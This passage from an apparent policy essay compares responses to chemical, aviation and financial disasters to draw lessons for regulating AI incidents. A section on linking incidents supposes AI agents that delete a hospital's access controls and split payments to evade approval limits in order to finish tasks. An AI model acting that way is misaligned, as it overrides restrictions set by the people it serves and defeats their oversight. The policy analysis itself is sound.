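Most people accepted that water had reached the tank and started a violent reaction, but they disagreed about how it got there. Papers Past's *Bhopal sabotage still considered possibility*, a newspaper report from December 1985, says that many experts blamed workers who had carelessly washed filter equipment near a connected pipe. Two of the plant's staff believed in sabotage because they could find no other way for the water to have got in. A third official at the plant conceded that there was "no direct evidence" of it. A press release accompanying an Indian scientific report called the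 theory "obviously an afterthought". However, the Indian government was suing the company, so neither side was neutral.

A better objection is that sabotage could explain how the reaction started, but not why a reaction in one tank killed thousands of people. Montgomery's list of suspected causes includes inadequate warning systems and faulty equipment. Union Carbide's vice president for safety, Jackson Browning, said that the plant had been violating safety regulations since July 1984 (Sikh Heritage Education, 1985). Company documents released many years later suggested that Union Carbide had also cut corners in the plant's design, according to edie's *Eighteen years on, new critical evidence on Bhopal disaster*. Even if an employee did add the water, someone else was responsible for the unsafe conditions that allowed one act to poison a city.

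The sabotage claim affected the argument over blame more than it affected American policy. Union Carbide could use it to blame someone outside its management. In 2016 a lawyer for the plant's former production manager was still arguing sabotage in a Bhopal court, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *India*. *Criminal Failure Chilling Effect* (2018), a history published by campaigners for the victims, says that no foreign defendant has faced a day in court. It attributes this mainly to the defendants' refusal to take part in the prosecution, so the sabotage claim should not be treated as the only reason.

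Congress passed the right-to-know law nearly a year after Union Carbide took a firmer position that sabotage had caused the leak. Legislators had little reason to stop because of that claim, since people living near a plant need to know what it stores whether a leak is caused by sabotage or carelessness.

### West, Texas, and the arson finding

A finding of crime did more to weaken the rule that followed an explosion in West, a small town in Texas. On 17 April 2013, a fire broke out at a fertiliser warehouse in the town. About 20 minutes later, ammonium nitrate stored there exploded, killing 15 people, including 12 firefighters and other emergency responders. Paulson (2026), in *From West, Texas, to Washington, DC*, reports that the blast also injured more than 160 people and damaged or destroyed over 150 buildings.

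Here, too, a proposal already existed. The D.C. Circuit's *Air Alliance Houston, et al v. EPA, et al* (2018), a federal appeals court ruling, notes that unions, environmental groups and others had petitioned EPA in July 2012. They wanted chemical plants to use safer technologies wherever feasible. After the explosion the process moved through the following steps:

- **August 2013:** President Obama ordered federal agencies to review the Risk Management Program, as EPA's chemical accident rules are known. The order bound agencies and not companies, so it counts as an official inquiry.
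- **July 2014:** EPA asked for comments on dozens of possible changes and received more than 100,000 responses.
- **March 2016:** EPA proposed a rule.
- **January 2017:** EPA issued the final rule, a week before Donald Trump became president.

The rule required companies to find the root cause of serious accidents and near misses and to hire outside auditors after an accident. Some companies also had to study safer technologies, though they did not have to adopt them. The rule also covered cooperation with local emergency services and information for the public.

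None of this would have applied to ammonium nitrate, the chemical that exploded at West, because it was not on the programme's list of regulated substances. EPA asked in 2014 whether to add it, but did not propose doing so. The explosion gave EPA a reason to reopen the rules, but much of their content came from elsewhere, including other accidents and recommendations by the Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal investigator.

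In May 2016, two months after EPA proposed the rule, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives announced that someone had set the fire deliberately. According to Texas Public Radio (2016), its investigators reviewed more than 400 interviews, photographs and videos, examined the scene and ran laboratory tests. They concluded that they had ruled out every reasonable accidental or natural cause. The bureau named no suspect, and its lead agent told reporters that nobody knew the motive, as The Texas Tribune (2016) reported. Like the sabotage theory at Bhopal, the finding relied heavily on ruling out other causes, so it could be wrong if investigators missed one. It also did not contradict an earlier federal finding that careless storage and poor emergency coordination had contributed to the disaster.

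EPA issued the final rule despite the arson finding, which the rule acknowledged. Opponents then used the finding to argue against the rule. In February 2017, an industry coalition that included the Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers petitioned EPA to "reconsider the entire focus" of the rule, according to The National Law Review. Under the new administration, EPA postponed the rule three times in the first half of 2017, the last time by 20 months.

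The D.C. Circuit struck down the 20-month delay in August 2018. It held that arson at West did not justify delaying the whole rule, because EPA had also relied on many other accidents. The cause of the fire was also irrelevant to the provisions on emergency response, and most of the dead were emergency responders. But the court left EPA free to change the rule through the normal procedure, which EPA did in 2019. EPA's *RMP Reconsideration Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2019) lists the arson finding among the reasons for the change, alongside cost, security and poor coordination with the workplace safety agency.

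The 2019 rule removed the requirements for outside audits, root-cause investigations and studies of safer technology before the March 2021 deadline for complying with them. EPA kept modified versions of the requirements that companies coordinate with local responders, hold emergency exercises and call a public meeting after an accident that harmed people outside the plant. These choices fit the arson argument, because a firefighter faces the same danger whoever lit the fire. They also fit a concern with cost, since the technology studies accounted for $70 million of the $88 million that EPA expected companies to save each year.

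The arson finding probably mattered less than the election. It gave a new administration a respectable argument for changes it had other reasons to make. Paulson points out that every administration since Obama's has amended the programme, with Democrats tightening it and Republicans loosening it.

The rule was also vulnerable because nobody had measured its benefits. In 2016 EPA estimated that chemical accidents caused about $275 million of on-site damage a year and that the proposed rule would cost $131 million a year, but it could not say how many accidents the rule would prevent. In 2019 it noted that significant accidents had fallen by more than half under the original requirements. Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* draws the opposite conclusion from more than 2,800 reported incidents and 113 deaths at regulated plants since 2004. Neither the decline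 nor these totals isolate the effect of the disputed provisions.

The Biden administration restored many of the lost provisions in March 2024 and added others, such as requirements on natural hazards. That rule is still in force, but many of its requirements do not apply until 2027. In February 2026 the second Trump administration proposed cutting the rule back. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) estimates that the proposal would save about $235 million to $242 million a year, mostly by dropping requirements on safer technology. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) reported in August that the comment period had closed and that lawyers expected a final rule before the end of the year. In late September, Earthjustice still described the cuts as a proposal.

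### Deaths and delay

| Accident and government | Deaths | Months to earlier steps | Months to binding rule | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seveso, European Community | None immediately | Proposed rule: 37 | 71 | Lasting enforcement |
| Bhopal, United States | At least 2,000 at first, thousands more later | Voluntary programme: 6 | 22 | Lasting enforcement |
| Institute, United States | None | None separate from Bhopal's | 14 (the same law) | Lasting enforcement |
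| West, United States | 15 | Official inquiry: 3; proposed rule: 35 | 45 | Binding rule, with lasting enforcement of some parts |

The number of deaths does not predict the outcome in these four cases. Seveso killed nobody immediately but led to a European system of regulation that bears its name. West killed 15 people, and the main prevention measures that followed have never taken full effect. Only the American law of 1986 arrived within two years of the accident, and it had a tested remedy and a bill that Congress already needed to pass. As a statute, it also cannot be repealed by a new administration alone. Because these accidents are all famous and all led to some rule, they can't show how often chemical accidents lead to none.

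### Which lessons apply to AI

Harm abroad can prompt a government to act. Bhopal killed thousands of people in a way that anyone could understand, and an accident in the United States soon followed. An AI incident abroad might lack both features. But it could be more directly relevant at home. After Bhopal, Americans had to ask whether a plant in West Virginia resembled one in India. A frontier developer often sells the same model in both countries, so legislators may see the relevance without a second incident at home.

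Chemical harm is physical, local and quickly visible. Hospitals can count the injured, and people who live beside a plant know they are at risk. Montgomery thought the success of the new chemical laws would depend largely on these residents requesting and using information. A misaligned agent could affect unrelated companies in several countries, and those companies might not know which model was involved. A right-to-know law for AI would therefore need somebody else to read the reports, probably a regulator with technical staff.

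The accusation of crime applies more directly to AI. After an AI agent causes harm, its developer could say that a user instructed the agent or that an intruder took control of it. Investigators could examine a tank at Bhopal and a burned building at West, but an AI developer may hold most of the evidence about its agent. A conclusion that someone must have tampered with the agent might then depend on the developer, which has the most to lose, ruling out other causes.

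A successful accusation of sabotage would also damage misalignment policy more than it damaged chemical policy. Duties to plan for emergencies survived the arson finding partly because they made sense whatever started the fire. The case for a rule about an AI system's own conduct depends much more on the cause of the incident. If officials decide a criminal directed the system, they may see only a need for better computer security. A duty to report and investigate every serious harmful action by an AI agent, even when the cause is disputed, would be harder to dismiss in this way.

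## Air crashes and the blaming of pilots

Union Carbide could blame one person for Bhopal only by alleging a crime. After an air crash, a company only has to point to the pilots, who were at the controls and have usually done something that looks wrong in hindsight. To guard against this, aviation has a well-developed system of investigators who work for neither the manufacturer nor the regulator and who ask why a trained crew made the mistake. But full investigations often take a year or more. In the case most like an AI incident, the American regulator grounded the aircraft only after a second crash.

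### How the 737 MAX software worked

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017. It had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to compensate. It worked like this:

1. A sensor near the nose measured the angle at which the aircraft met the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.
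2. When the reading was too high, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots.
3. The pilots could counteract this with a switch, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again a few seconds later.

If the sensor failed, the software could repeatedly push a safely flying aircraft towards the ground. It would be working as Boeing had designed it, but with false information. Boeing counted on the pilots to recognise the problem and cut power to the motor that moved the tail.

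Early evidence suggested that pilots might not respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in time. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to one. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, assumed four seconds. Boeing noted the result in at least six internal documents but has found no record of telling the FAA. With the FAA's agreement, Boeing also left MCAS out of the information it gave pilots. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

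### Five months between two crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA issued an emergency directive within days, telling crews how to respond if the tail moved by itself. The directive did not mention the MCAS software. Boeing named it in a message to airlines that November, and newspapers soon reported that pilots had not known it existed.

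Boeing's public statements that month drew attention to the airline's repairs and to what the crew had failed to do. Both points had some basis. Technicians had fitted a badly calibrated sensor the day before the crash, and another crew had landed the same aircraft safely that evening despite the same fault. Lion Air's poor safety record also made it easier to believe that the airline was to blame.

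The design also made it easy to blame the crew. In late November, a Boeing official told the union representing American Airlines pilots that MCAS was not a "single-point failure" system, meaning one that a single fault can cause to fail, because the trained pilot was part of the system and served as the backup. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, later told House committee staff that the discoveries about MCAS had not raised serious concerns for him, because the design assumed that pilots would intervene. When a manufacturer treats a person as the backup for its software, it can describe almost any software failure as that person's failure. The same will be true of AI agents that a human is supposed to supervise.

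About a month after the crash, the FAA privately estimated that the MAX would have around 15 more fatal crashes if Boeing did not fix MCAS. Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) reports that this figure was for a fleet of 4,800 jets, and Good Morning America gives the period as about 45 years, or about one crash every three years. The FAA projected this many crashes even though, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), it had concluded that 99 out of 100 crews would react correctly within 10 seconds.

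The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, which a Boeing official expected to take about six weeks. Stephen Dickson, who took over the FAA in 2019, conceded that the FAA's estimate showed an unacceptable risk. According to AIAA's *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019), he told Congress that the agency had believed its emergency directive was sufficient. The public learned of the estimate only in December 2019, more than a year after the FAA made it.

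On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the European Union did so the day after. The FAA followed on 13 March, citing wreckage and satellite tracking that showed similarities between the two flights.

### What the second crash changed

By March 2019 the FAA already knew about the single sensor, the repeated activation and its own estimate. The second crash mainly changed how likely it seemed that the aircraft itself was to blame. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how large that change could be:

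new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the aircraft is defective ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

Two similar accidents can be far more than twice as persuasive as one. To use invented numbers, suppose an official thought after the Lion Air crash that there was a 20 per cent chance the aircraft had a dangerous defect, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that the chance of a similar crash within five months was 10 per cent if the aircraft was defective and 0.1 per cent if it was not. The second crash would multiply the odds of a defect by 100, to 25 to 1, or a probability of about 96 per cent.

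Besides being a repeat, the second crash involved an airline with a better reputation than Lion Air, Ethiopian Airlines, which made blaming the airline less convincing. Eight of the dead were also American. Still, the House committee opened its investigation only after the second crash, and within days of it.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on 27 December 2020 as part of a large spending bill. It required manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about software such as MCAS, and it tightened the FAA's control over company employees who approve designs on the agency's behalf. It also required the FAA to review its assumptions about how pilots react. The act is close to what a misalignment law would have to do, because it regulates how a company designs and tests an automated system, not just how people use it.

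The act came just under 26 months after the Lion Air crash and 21 months after the Ethiopian Airlines crash. It therefore falls within the two-year limit used for the base rate only when counting from the second crash. Anyone forecasting the effect of an AI incident faces the same choice of starting point, because an incident that appears to have led to nothing may turn out to be the first of a pair.

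### The Grand Canyon collision and the act of 1958

The federal agency that certified the MAX was also created in response to more than one accident. On 30 June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in Arizona, killing all 128 people on board. Controllers did not keep aircraft apart in that airspace, so each crew was responsible for seeing the other. Federal investigators concluded that the pilots had not seen each other in time, but could not establish why. The possible factors they listed included clouds, the limited view from a cockpit, and a shortage of air traffic control staff and equipment.

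President Eisenhower had already appointed an adviser to plan better air traffic facilities months before the collision. In 1957 Congress created a temporary board to modernise the system, but not yet a permanent agency with authority over all aircraft.

Two more collisions followed in the spring of 1958, each between an airliner and a military jet. The first, near Las Vegas in April, killed 49 people, and the second, over Maryland in May, killed 12. Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act that August, just under 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision and four months after the one near Las Vegas. The act created the Federal Aviation Agency, later renamed the Federal Aviation Administration, and gave it responsibility for airspace that civilian and military aircraft shared.

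Both aircraft in the 1956 Grand Canyon collision were civilian, so that accident supported spending more on controllers and radar. The 1958 collisions showed that nobody had full authority over both civilian and military flights, a problem that only a change in the law could fix. A second AI incident might likewise matter most for showing what remedy is needed.

### Colgan Air and the organised families

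A single accident can put an issue on the government agenda, even when investigators blame the pilot. On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop crashed into a house near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US civil aviation accidents, attributed the crash to the captain, who responded to a stall warning by pulling the nose up instead of lowering it.

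Investigators also found that the pilot had failed several flight tests, some of which the airline had not known about, and that the first officer had travelled across the country overnight to get to work. These findings shifted attention from the pilot's error to how regional airlines hired, trained and rested their crews.

Relatives of the dead organised and travelled to Washington repeatedly to press for changes. At the end of July 2010, Congress passed a law covering pilot training, fatigue and employment records, and the president signed it on 1 August, less than 18 months after the crash. As with the right-to-know law after Bhopal, it helped that Congress already needed to pass a bill, in this case to extend the FAA's funding. The families later returned to defend the law when airlines tried to loosen it.

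The best-known provision led the FAA to require most new airline first officers to have 1,500 hours of flying experience. Both Colgan pilots had more than that, so the requirement would not have kept either of them out of the cockpit. Well-organised campaigners can get a law passed after one accident, but the law may not address what the investigators found.

### Washington, January 2025

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was flying at 278 feet on a route with a 200-foot ceiling. Even at 200 feet, a helicopter on that route could be only about 75 feet from a jet coming in to land, according to the NTSB.

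Near misses had been common. The NTSB counted 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, an average of 390 a month (Michigan Public, 2025). A close encounter meant that the two came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

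People had also reported the danger. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chairwoman Homendy (2026) told Congress that pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls with helicopters in under five years. (The match with the 85 closest encounters is a coincidence.) Controllers had proposed moving the helicopter route, but FAA managers rejected the idea. An FAA system built to detect risky events produced 874 alerts for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, but staff classified none of them as a near midair collision. The staff had mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule.

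The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA first among the causes, for placing the helicopter route so close to a landing path and for failing to act on data and recommendations. It also lists the helicopter crew's failure to stay clear of the jet. The NTSB could easily have blamed only the crew, who had twice told the controller that they could see the jet.

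The FAA restricted helicopters near the airport two days after the collision. In March 2025, three days after the NTSB urged it to act, it permanently closed part of the route. Its binding rule imposing permanent restrictions took effect on 23 January 2026. An existing regulator with clear authority could do all this within a year.

Congress was slower and less consistent. Its first legislative response to the collision was a provision in the annual defence act of 18 December 2025 (Wilson, *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2025). The provision requires military training helicopters around Washington to transmit a warning of their position to nearby aircraft, but officials can waive the requirement on national security grounds (Roll Call, *NDAA makes exceptions on DC military flight restrictions*, 2025). Homendy "vehemently" opposed the provision as a retreat from existing safety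 measures (WTOP, *The US House OK'd the 2026 NDAA*).

The main bill, the ROTOR Act, would require aircraft in busy airspace to carry equipment that shows pilots the traffic around them. It would also narrow the military's exemption from broadcasting its own aircraft's positions. The Senate passed it unanimously in December 2025. Rose (2026), in *U.S. House rejects aviation safety bill after Pentagon abruptly withdraws support*, reports that the House then voted 264 to 133 in favour, under a procedure that required two-thirds. The bill therefore failed, but would have passed if one opponent had switched sides.

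After months of negotiation over a rival House bill, the leaders of the main committees announced a compromise on 7 December 2026. *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the compromise sets a 2031 date for the new equipment. The leaders expected to attach it to a year-end package, according to *Moran celebrates safety reform deal to prevent another DC midair collision* (JC Post, 2026), but Congress had not yet voted on it. The victims' families had lobbied throughout, much as the Colgan families did, so organisation alone does not explain why one campaign succeeded sooner.

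| Case | Deaths | Months from first accident to main law | Months from last accident to main law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Canyon, 1956, and two collisions in 1958 | 189 | 25 | 3 |
| Colgan Air, 2009 | 50 | 17 | 17 |
| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | 346 | 25 | 21 |
| Washington, 2025 | 67 | Not passed after 22 | Not passed after 22 |

### Recorders, standing investigators and confidential reports

Crash recorders preserve what the people involved saw, heard and did. In the Washington collision, the controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet. The helicopter's recorder showed that a crew member had pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words "pass behind that". Anyone who heard only the tower's side would conclude that the crew had ignored a clear instruction. An earlier message had also reached the helicopter without the word "circling", which would have told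 the crew that the jet was turning towards a different runway.

Regulations require airliners to carry recorders built to survive a crash. An AI agent's log may hold more detail than a cockpit recorder, but the developer may keep it only briefly, or where nobody else can read it.

A standing investigator has staff, legal powers and a method before anything goes wrong. The NTSB has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975, so it can fault the FAA, which is part of that department. It lets manufacturers and airlines contribute technical expertise but writes the conclusions itself. Courts cannot use those conclusions to award damages, which makes companies somewhat less afraid to cooperate. Cooperation is still not guaranteed, and Homendy complained that the FAA had repeatedly failed to hand over information during the Washington investigation.

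The NTSB can't make rules, however. After a collision in Alaska in 2019, it recommended that air tour operators in busy areas carry the kind of traffic display that the ROTOR Act would now require more widely. The FAA replied in November 2024 that current requirements were adequate, and the Washington collision came two months later. According to an NTSB simulation, such equipment could have first alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact, 40 seconds earlier than the first alert they received. By the NTSB's hearing in mid-2025, a senior FAA official supported a requirement. The recommendation had little effect by itself, but because of it Congress had a tested remedy available when the accident happened.

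Confidential reporting reveals dangers that have not yet killed anyone. In December 1974, an airliner descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. Weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed. In 1976 the government set up a national reporting system and had NASA run it, so that pilots would not have to report their mistakes to their regulator, the FAA. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations that they report promptly.

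Reports are useful only if someone is responsible for acting on them. In the years before the Washington collision, the FAA had pilot reports, controller reports and radar data, but no agreed definition of "too close", and nobody combined the evidence into an assessment of the risk. The Army also had a reporting system, but its brigade safety manager knew of no report about a near collision in the area. A database of AI incidents could also fail by receiving few reports or by receiving thousands that nobody analyses.

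### Whether anyone would link two AI incidents

The two MAX crashes were easy to link because both aircraft were the same new model, both crashed within minutes of take-off, and satellite data showed similar flight paths. Journalists could compare them on the day of the second crash.

Two AI incidents with the same cause might look unrelated. Suppose an agent deletes a hospital's access controls because they are stopping it from updating a schedule. Three months later, another agent splits a payment into smaller amounts to avoid a company's approval limit. Both agents run on the same model, and both removed or evaded a restriction to finish a task. But they have different product names and customers. The hospital reports a computer failure to a health regulator, and the company suspects an employee of fraud. Neither may know which model was involved, and the developer may have updated the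 model between the two incidents.

The second incident persuades people only if they notice its similarity to the first. In the Bayesian example, the second crash multiplied the odds by 100 because a similar crash was so unlikely without a defect. A hospital's computer failure provides almost no evidence about a company's missing approval, so officials who see the incidents as unrelated will barely change their minds. Conversely, if two harmful incidents involve the same famous chatbot, the public may assume a common cause even if a criminal directed one of them.

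After an AI incident, investigators could put copies of the model in the same situation a thousand times to see how often it fails, which they cannot do with an airliner. If it regularly evaded the restriction, one incident might be enough to show a general problem. Investigators would need the exact version of the model, its instructions and the tools it was using, so someone would have to preserve these straight after the incident. A report that recorded the model version and described what the agent did, not only the damage, would also help people to connect the incident with later ones.

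## Financial failures and the laws that were ready

The second MAX crash gave regulators new evidence about the aircraft. In finance, a second scandal sometimes adds little evidence but removes the opposition to an existing bill. The Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals came less than seven months apart, and Congress was considering much the same proposals before and after WorldCom.

### Enron, WorldCom and the same bill

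Enron, an energy trading company that had hidden debts and inflated its profits, went bankrupt on 2 December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned large consulting fees from Enron, so it had a reason not to upset its client. By February 2002, thirteen congressional committees and subcommittees were investigating, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Wrestling with Reform*. In April the House passed a fairly mild bill by 334 to 90. The bill would create a body to oversee accountants but leave most of the details to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets.

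A stronger remedy was available. In 2000, Arthur Levitt, then SEC chairman, had tried to stop accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audited. The accountants won support from both parties in Congress and defeated most of his plan. Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, calls Levitt a textbook policy entrepreneur. After Enron, he and his former chief accountant supplied much of the content of the Democrats' bills. Senator Paul Sarbanes was a willing sponsor. He chaired the Senate Banking Committee because one senator had left the Republican Party in 2001, giving Democrats control of the Senate.

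Reform stalled anyway. Republicans on the committee submitted more than a hundred amendments, most of them from Phil Gramm, its senior Republican. Sarbanes needed until the end of May to satisfy his own party. He then spent several weeks winning over Michael Enzi, the only certified public accountant in the Senate, who wanted the new oversight board to include accountants. The committee approved the bill on 18 June by 17 votes to 4. Even so, the Senate's Democratic leader had hoped for a vote only after the August recess, and opponents thought the pressure for reform created by Enron had faded.

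On 25 June WorldCom, a telecommunications company that Arthur Andersen had also audited, disclosed that it had inflated its profits. The Democratic leader soon predicted 80 votes for the bill. Both chambers passed the final version on 25 July, the Senate unanimously and the House with three votes against, as the Los Angeles Times (2002) reported. President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July, 35 days after WorldCom's disclosure. The act created the oversight board, banned auditors from selling many consulting services to their clients and made executives certify their companies' accounts.

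The opposition to the bill had changed much more than the bill itself. Romano cites a trade newspaper's judgement that the accountants' lobbying "effectively stopped the day WorldCom hit". Business groups also split. The Business Roundtable, which represents large corporations, supported the Senate bill, but the Chamber of Commerce, which has many small members, opposed it.

Congress was under other pressures besides WorldCom. Share prices had fallen by more than a third in a year, and elections were four months away. Between January and July 2002, 77 per cent of the business stories on the main television networks' evening news were about corporate scandals, up from 11 per cent in the same months of 2001. The SEC Historical Society concludes that if the scandals had ended with Enron, the milder House bill would probably have been the basis for reform. Nobody can test that, but it is plausible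 because the Senate bill had stalled.

Romano thinks the act suffered because Congress passed it so quickly. She examines four of its corporate governance requirements and argues that research gave little reason to expect them to help investors. Legislators barely discussed three of the four. For example, the committee had decided that companies should only have to disclose loans to their executives, but the Senate banned such loans without debate three days after the president criticised them in a speech. The SEC Historical Society rejects the claim that Congress drew up the act in haste. Both accounts could be right, because many of the ideas were old but few legislators had examined them. A proposal that is ready may not address what went wrong, as with the 1,500-hour rule after the Colgan crash.

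The act has lasted, though in 2010 Congress exempted smaller companies from one of its costliest requirements. Better Markets (2025), a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, was still opposing attempts to weaken the act.

### Long-Term Capital Management and a law that loosened the rules

Four years before WorldCom, a financial shock led to less regulation. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund (a private investment fund for wealthy clients and institutions), had borrowed about $25 for every dollar of its own. In 1998 it lost more than $4 billion in a few months. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that a sudden collapse would spread losses through the markets, so in September it persuaded 14 banks and securities firms to rescue the fund with about $3.6 billion of their own money.

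The fund also held derivatives with a face value of more than $1 trillion. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), had asked for comments on whether the government should regulate derivatives that firms traded privately. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and Levitt, who then ran the SEC, publicly objected that her inquiry could cast doubt on the legality of existing contracts.

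The near-collapse seemed to support Born, but she had no powerful sponsor. In October, about four weeks after the rescue, Congress temporarily barred her agency from writing new rules for these derivatives. In December 2000 it passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which exempted most of them from regulation.

The successful rescue probably weakened the case for reform. It used no public money and few people outside finance suffered, so supporters of deregulation could treat it as proof that private firms can contain such failures. A company that stops a dangerous AI agent in time could make the same argument.

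### The 2008 crisis, Dodd-Frank and the 2018 rollback

The next crisis spread well beyond the financial industry. The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008, and the government rescued the insurer AIG, which had sold derivatives that insured other firms against mortgage losses. Millions of Americans lost jobs or homes.

President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on 21 July 2010, 22 months after Lehman's bankruptcy. Some of its ideas predated the crisis. It regulated most of the derivatives that had worried Born, and it created a consumer finance agency that the law professor Elizabeth Warren had proposed in 2007. The administration had published a detailed plan in June 2009, and Democrats controlled both chambers of Congress.

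Banks lobbied against the bill throughout, whereas the opposition in 2002 had collapsed. The Senate passed the final bill by 60 votes to 39, and it had needed 60 votes to end debate. The act left hundreds of rules for agencies to write, and its opponents could contest each one.

In May 2018, with support from some Democrats, Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced stricter federal standards from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had a little over $200 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers and its own supervisors, and also found that the weaker standards after 2018 had made supervision less effective.

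Most of Dodd-Frank survived, but the main rollback came almost eight years after the act, so a check on enforcement after five years would have missed it. Downs's account of fading concern fits this case if we add that banks kept caring about the rules after most voters had stopped.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The closest financial precedent for interacting AI agents is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when different firms' trading programs reacted to one another within seconds. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points and then recovered to close down 348, according to Kelley Drye's *SEC Approves Stock-By-Stock Circuit Breaker Rules* (2010).

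The SEC and the CFTC published preliminary findings within two weeks and a full explanation on 30 September. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote that explanation at length. In New York time, it runs as follows:

1. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the trading volume of the previous minute, whatever the price.
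2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, absorbed some of the contracts at first and then traded them among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.
3. By 2:45:28, buyers' orders had almost vanished. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, after which the price of the futures stabilised and began to recover.
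4. By then the selling had spread to individual shares and funds. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier.

The selling program raised its sales target when trading volume rose, as if higher volume meant the market could absorb more sales. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in a minute, its target for the next minute would be 900. If fast traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 20,000, the target would rise to 1,800, although no new buyers had arrived.

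On this account, the harm came from the combination of programs, each of which ran as instructed. The crash therefore doesn't fit neatly into misalignment, misuse or malfunction. An investigator who examined any one program alone might have found nothing wrong.

Not everyone accepted the explanation. The fund company, Waddell & Reed, said that markets normally absorbed trades of that size easily and that the price had risen during its selling (FOW, *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*). Using records that identified the account behind each futures trade, Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. These traders and the market's other short-term middlemen never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010)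 concluded that there was "no one culprit".

### Trading halts in 35 days, an audit trail in 14 years

The first remedy came before there was an agreed cause. On 10 June 2010, 35 days after the crash, the SEC (2010) approved a rule that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. The full explanation appeared nearly four months later. The stock exchanges and the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body had proposed the rule, adapting the existing halts for a fall in the whole market, which the flash crash had not triggered. The new halts began as a six-month trial for the shares in the S&P 500, and in September the SEC extended them to about twice as many companies. A more refined system later replaced them and is now permanent.

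The second remedy was a record of every order. Gensler (2023), who by then chaired the SEC, recalled that regulators had no consolidated order data readily available during the crash. The SEC proposed this record, called the consolidated audit trail, three weeks after the crash, so the two remedies started at almost the same time. But it adopted the rule only in July 2012 and approved the industry's plan for carrying it out in 2016. The exchanges did not report the system fully working until July 2024, 14 years after the crash.

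Much of the later trouble was over cost and privacy. In 2016 the SEC expected the system to cost about $56 million a year. The original budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, partly because trading had grown much more than expected, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). The trading firm Citadel Securities and an industry group sued over who should pay, and a court overturned the funding plan in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025). Critics also objected to keeping investors' personal details in a single database, and the SEC has since stopped requiring firms to report those details.

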